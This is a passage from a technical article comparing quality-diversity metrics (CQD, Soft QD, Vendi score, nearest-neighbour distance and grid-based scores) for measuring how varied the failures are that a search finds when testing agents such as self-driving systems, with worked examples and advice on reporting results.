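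### Random targets with a charge for distance

Kent and colleagues designed the Continuous Quality Diversity (CQD) score around a user who wants a solution with particular descriptor values, such as a crash at 20 km/h, and may accept one that is slightly off. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw random target points in descriptor space.
2. Choose several weights θ between 0 and 1. A higher weight means that the user is less willing to accept a miss.
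3. For each target and weight, find the stored solution with the highest value of f / (f_max − f_min) − θ·δ / δ_max. Here f is the solution's fitness and δ its distance from the target. The divisors are the range of fitness and the largest possible distance.
4. Average these values.

Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1 and the only descriptor is impact speed, from 0 to 80 km/h. An archive holds a crash of severity 0.9 at 60 km/h and one of severity 0.6 at 20 km/h. For a target of 20 km/h, the second crash has a value of 0.6 whatever the weight θ on distance. The first is half the range away, so its value is 0.9 − 0.5θ, which is higher than the second's when θ is below 0.6.

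The weights take the place of cell size, and weights between 0 and 1 penalize distance from the target only lightly. A single crash of severity 1 at 40 km/h is on average a quarter of the range from a random target, so with an average weight of 0.5 it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875. An archive with a crash of severity 0.8 at every speed scores lower, at 0.8. If the weights run from 0 to 4 instead, the single crash scores 0.5 and the full archive still scores 0.8. Kent and colleagues mention weights above 1 but did not try them.

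Adding a constant to all fitness values cannot change how the CQD score ranks archives, which is an advantage over the QD-score. The CQD score assigns exactly one solution to each target, so the constant raises every archive's score by the same amount.

A second version replaces the penalty for distance with a tolerance β. Each target contributes the fitness of the best solution within β of it, or zero if there is none. With β at a tenth of the range, the single crash is within β of 20% of the targets and scores 0.2, against 0.8 for the full archive. With β at half the range, it is within β of all of them and scores 1. β works much like a cell size, and zero again has to be a sensible value for finding nothing. A third version measures the area under the trade-off curve between fitness and closeness for each target, and needs neither weights nor a tolerance.

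Kent and colleagues tried the CQD score on a standard optimisation problem with six inputs and two descriptors. They compared MAP-Elites with Sobol sampling, which spreads its trials evenly over the inputs, and with BOP-Elites, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next trial.

| Method | Evaluations | Average CQD score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOP-Elites | 700 | 0.792 | 0.001 |
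| MAP-Elites | 90,000 | 0.792 | 0.001 |
| Sobol sampling | 90,000 | 0.606 | 0.011 |

BOP-Elites thus matched MAP-Elites with less than 1% of the evaluations. The third version of the score showed a similar result. Kent and colleagues did not report QD-scores for these runs, so the experiment does not show whether the methods would have ranked differently on a grid.

### Smooth influence around each test

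The Soft QD score of Hedayatian and Nikolaidis treats each solution as a lamp that lights up the descriptor space around it. The light is as strong as the solution's fitness at its own position and fades with distance. At any point b, only the strongest light counts:

v(b) = maxᵢ fᵢ · exp(−‖b − bᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The score is the integral of v over the whole space. The width σ replaces the cell size. With σ = 10 km/h, two crashes of severity 1 at 40 and 60 km/h score 1.68 times as much as one alone, because their contributions to v overlap. Two crashes at 39 and 41 km/h score only 1.08 times as much as one, regardless of where a grid's borders would have been.

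Hedayatian and Nikolaidis proved that adding a solution, or raising the fitness of one, never lowers the score as long as fitness is not negative. They also proved that as σ shrinks towards zero, the score, divided by the score of a single solution with fitness 1, approaches the sum of the fitness of all solutions. This sum equals the QD-score on a grid so fine that no two solutions share a cell. With a very small σ, near-copies therefore count as separate failures, as they do with very small cells.

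The score still depends on the limits set for the descriptors. If the integral stops at the edge of the permitted range, a failure exactly on the edge adds value to only half as much space as one in the middle, and with two descriptors a failure in a corner adds value to only a quarter as much. This could undervalue failures at extreme speeds or distances. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis used the score to derive their search method, SQUAD, and judged the results by other measures. A tester could estimate the integral by averaging v over random points.

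*Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) describes a similar measure that ignores fitness. The measure integrates a decreasing function of the distance from each point in space to the nearest item. Adding an exact duplicate doesn't change it, and adding any new item raises it. The Soft QD score behaves the same way when all failures are equally severe.

### The effective number of different failures

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct items a collection amounts to. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a similarity between every two items, which is 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. For n items these similarities form an n by n matrix K. The eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n add up to 1 and act like the shares of separate groups. The score is

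Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score equals n if all n items are completely different and 1 if they are all the same. For two items with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 1.75.

Friedman and Dieng object that counting filled bins requires picking a bin size. But their own score requires picking a similarity function. For descriptors, a common choice is exp(−distance²/w²), where w is the kernel width. The next table gives the scores of two crashes of severity 1 at 40 and 60 km/h, with the Soft QD score relative to that of a single crash:

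| Width σ or w | Soft QD score | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 10 km/h | 1.68 | 2.00 |
| 20 km/h | 1.38 | 1.87 |
| 80 km/h | 1.10 | 1.15 |

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis scale every descriptor to run from 0 to 1 and set w² to a sixth of the number of descriptors, so that two random points have a similarity of roughly 0.37. This kernel is so wide that, with two descriptors, failures that differ by a tenth of the range on one and match on the other have a similarity of 0.97. In their linear projection experiments, SQUAD's 1,024 solutions counted as at most 9.2 effective solutions. With this width, a tester can use the score to judge whether failures spread across the space, but not whether they fill it densely.

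Unlike coverage, the Vendi score can fall when a search finds more crashes. Two completely different crashes score 2. If the search then finds eight copies of the first, nine of the ten crashes are of one kind and the score drops to 1.38. Removing near-copies before scoring would avoid this, but it requires a definition of a near-copy. Keeping one crash per grid cell is one way to do this, but it makes the score depend on cell size again.

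The quality-weighted Vendi score multiplies the Vendi score by the average fitness, which must be positive. This score can also fall when a search adds a mild failure to a set of severe ones.

### Distance to the nearest neighbour

The simplest measure averages each failure's distance to its nearest neighbour:

(1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ ‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖

Crashes at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h have an average distance to their nearest neighbour of 10 km/h. Adding a sixth crash at 31 km/h lowers the average to 6.8, even though the search still has the first five. The number of failures kept therefore affects this measure, much as cell size affects scores on a grid, so testers should compare random samples of equal size, as in the comparison of final failure states on Lunar Lander.

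The result also depends on the units of the descriptors, as the borders of irregular cells do. Dividing each descriptor by its range removes this dependence. A difference of 20 km/h on a range of 80 km/h then counts as much as a difference of 10 m on a range of 40 m.

Averaging the distance between all pairs, instead of between nearest neighbours, has a worse fault, because a collection with duplicates can get the highest possible average (*Measuring Diversity*, 2024). Two crashes at 0 km/h and two at 80 km/h have an average distance of 53 km/h, while four crashes spread evenly over the same range average only 44 km/h.

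Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures based on distances or similarities. They built collections of 10,000 points that differed only in the number of groups, how evenly the points were distributed among them, or how far apart the groups were, and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. No measure was best on all three tasks. On real sentences, the average correlation with the correct order was 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Su and colleagues advise against using the average distance between all pairs, which Zhao and colleagues used to show that Q-DEG's environments looked more varied. That finding would be firmer if a second measure supported it.

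The benchmark has limits for agent testing. Its collections were all the same size, so it could not show how much a measure depends on the number of failures. Su and colleagues also kept settings such as kernel widths fixed, so they did not test how these affect the results.

### When the rankings agree

*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* applies both kinds of measure to the same runs. Its linear projection task comes with four, eight or 16 descriptors. With four, the QD-score and the quality-weighted Vendi score put the same three methods first, in the same order. With eight, the two best methods by QD-score come fifth and sixth by the quality-weighted Vendi score. These are the six leading methods with 16 descriptors:

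| Method | Coverage | Vendi score | QD-score | Quality-weighted Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MEGA | 97.5% | 3.95 | 62,527 | 234 |
| SSoM | 68.5% | 7.94 | 52,048 | 584 |
| STCH-Set | 68.2% | 7.94 | 51,836 | 584 |
| SQUAD | 68.4% | 6.61 | 51,390 | 481 |
| SoM | 68.5% | 7.97 | 50,475 | 564 |
| CMA-MAEGA | 68.6% | 4.74 | 46,341 | 298 |

CMA-MEGA, the version of CMA-ME that uses gradients, has by far the highest QD-score of the six methods and the lowest quality-weighted Vendi score. Much of its QD-score lead probably comes from the number of solutions stored. Its archive had room for 10,000, while SQUAD and the paper's own methods (SSoM, STCH-Set and SoM) kept 1,024 each. Judging from the scores, the evaluation grid had about 1,024 cells. By the formula for random filling, 1,024 evenly scattered solutions would fill 63% of these cells and 10,000 would fill nearly all of them. CMA-MEGA's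 low Vendi score indicates that its many solutions were still close together.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's picture-making task, which has five descriptors, shows a smaller discrepancy of this sort. CMA-MAEGA covered slightly more of the cells than SQUAD (5.85% against 5.68%) but had a lower Vendi score (3.93 against 5.49).

The two kinds of measure can also disagree because poor solutions affect them differently. In a task with seven descriptors, where the methods generated varied pictures of a film detective, SSoM had the highest QD-score, 3,080 against 2,550 for SQUAD, but its quality-weighted Vendi score was 19 against SQUAD's 151. The QD-score counts only the best solution in each cell, while the weighted Vendi score uses the average fitness of everything stored, and SSoM had stored many poor pictures. In failure search, harmless tests stored alongside severe crashes would lower the weighted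 score in the same way.

The offset problem occurred in the same task. Dominated Novelty Search had the highest coverage of all methods, 10.2%, but its QD-score was −11,270, lower than that of an empty archive, because many of its pictures had negative fitness and the study added no offset.

### What to publish

Most of these disagreements come from choices that readers could vary themselves if they had the raw results. Testers should therefore publish every test they ran, including those that never entered an archive. Each entry should include the test's settings and random seed, its descriptors in their original units, its fitness before any offset or rescaling, whether the agent failed, and the test's position in the run. Storing 30 numbers for each of 5,000 tests takes little more than a megabyte. Readers can then choose their own cells, offset, threshold or kernel width, and can shorten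 a run to match the number of tests in another study.

For the headline figures, testers should still set the descriptor ranges, the offset and the failure threshold before the first run, and base the ranges on the system where possible, for instance on the car's top speed. They should report results outside the range separately, so that one odd crash still appears in the report without stretching the grid. A single threshold hides how failure coverage changes with severity, which an archive profile can show. If failure means a severity of at least some threshold, and the tester divides the profile's counts by the total number of cells, as Grillotti and colleagues do, the curve gives the failure coverage at every threshold. For the driving archive with 16 cells, coverage falls from 37.5% at a threshold of 0 to 18.75% at 0.5 and 6.25% at 0.85.

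All methods in a study should share one evaluation grid that none of them searched on, and the study should publish the borders or centres of the grid's cells. Reporting only the number of cells is not enough, as SQUAD's results with 16 descriptors show. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis report a coverage of 91.1%, while *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* reports 68.4%, although the average fitness, highest fitness and Vendi score are identical to the last digit. Both papers state that they used 512 cells, but this cannot be right for the later paper, which gives CMA-MEGA a QD-score of 62,527. With 512 cells, CMA-MEGA's average fitness would have to be at least 122, and its best solution had a fitness of only 77. The results are consistent with about 1,024 cells. The random-filling formula predicts a similar drop in coverage, from 86% to 63%, when 1,024 solutions are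 placed in 1,024 cells instead of 512.

Because no single resolution is correct, a plot should show the scores at several. For two descriptors and 5,000 tests, the number of bands per descriptor could start at 1 and double repeatedly up to 64, which gives 4,096 cells. On much finer grids, the scores would mostly reflect the number of tests. In the earlier example of two searches, the plot would show search B ahead on grids of fewer than 40 cells and search A ahead on finer ones. An engineer who regards crashes within 8 km/h of each other as the same problem could read off the result at ten cells. Users of the Soft QD or Vendi score can similarly plot it at several widths.

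Finally, the plot needs a curve for random testing with the same budget. Coverage of 60% is unimpressive if random tests reach 58%, and even 12% may be a good result if they reach 3%. The budget should count every run of the agent, so a search that runs each test four times gets a quarter as many tests. The study must state how it drew the random tests, since a wider range of pedestrian positions can make random testing look better or worse.

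### Merging fine cells

Even without the full log, a fine archive is enough to calculate the scores on any coarser grid whose cells are made up of whole fine cells. The best test in a merged cell is the best of the elites in its parts:

best(c₁ ∪ … ∪ cₘ) = max(best(c₁), …, best(cₘ))

A test less severe than the elite of its fine cell cannot be the elite of the merged cell either, so the elites alone are enough to compute the QD-score after merging. Merging the 4 by 4 driving grid into a 2 by 2 grid puts the elites with severities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 in one cell, and only the 0.9 remains. The other three cells have severities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The QD-score is 1.7, the same as the score computed from the full log.

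The grids must nest, so that each coarse cell is made up of whole fine cells. Fifty bands can merge into 25, 10, 5, 2 or 1, but not into 20, because some borders would cut through fine cells. Powers of two are convenient because they can be halved repeatedly. Irregular cells can also merge if the tester assigns each fine cell whole to a larger group.

The archive must also have kept the fittest test in every cell, which CMA-MAE's own search archive does not do. If failure is a separate verdict rather than something decided by a fitness threshold, each cell needs a mark that records whether the agent ever failed there, and a merged cell counts as failing if any of its parts has the mark.

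The archive alone is not enough to compute the score for a finer division. In the earlier example, the band from 40 to 60 km/h contains a crash of severity 0.9 at 42 km/h and one of severity 0.6 at 58 km/h, and the archive keeps only the first. If someone later splits the band at 50 km/h, the archive gives one filled cell and a QD-score of 0.9, while the log gives two filled cells and a score of 1.5. With only the archive, a reader can tell only that the score after the split lies between 0.9 and 1.8.

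Merging changes only the scoring, so it does not show what a search on coarser cells would have found.

### Why grids remain useful

A grid is easy to read. Each cell has a plain meaning, such as "40–60 km/h, pedestrian under 10 m away", and a developer can replay the crash stored in it. An empty cell shows where to test next. A Vendi score of 3.95 may describe the overall spread better, but it gives the developer no crash to replay and no region to test next.

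Grids also require little computation. Sorting a test into a regular grid takes one short calculation, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of tests. The Vendi score for n tests requires the eigenvalues of an n by n matrix, which take time proportional to n³ to compute. That is manageable for 5,000 tests, but 50,000 would take about a thousand times as long unless the tester accepts an approximation.

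A grid is usually adequate for comparisons within one fixed setup. Suppose a team tests each new version of a driving agent with the same search, budget, failure threshold, cells and pair of descriptors. If the number of failing cells falls from 60 to 20 between versions, and the drop holds over several repeated runs, it is due to the agent, since nothing else has changed. A measure without cells is more worth adding when methods store different numbers of tests, or when there are many descriptors.
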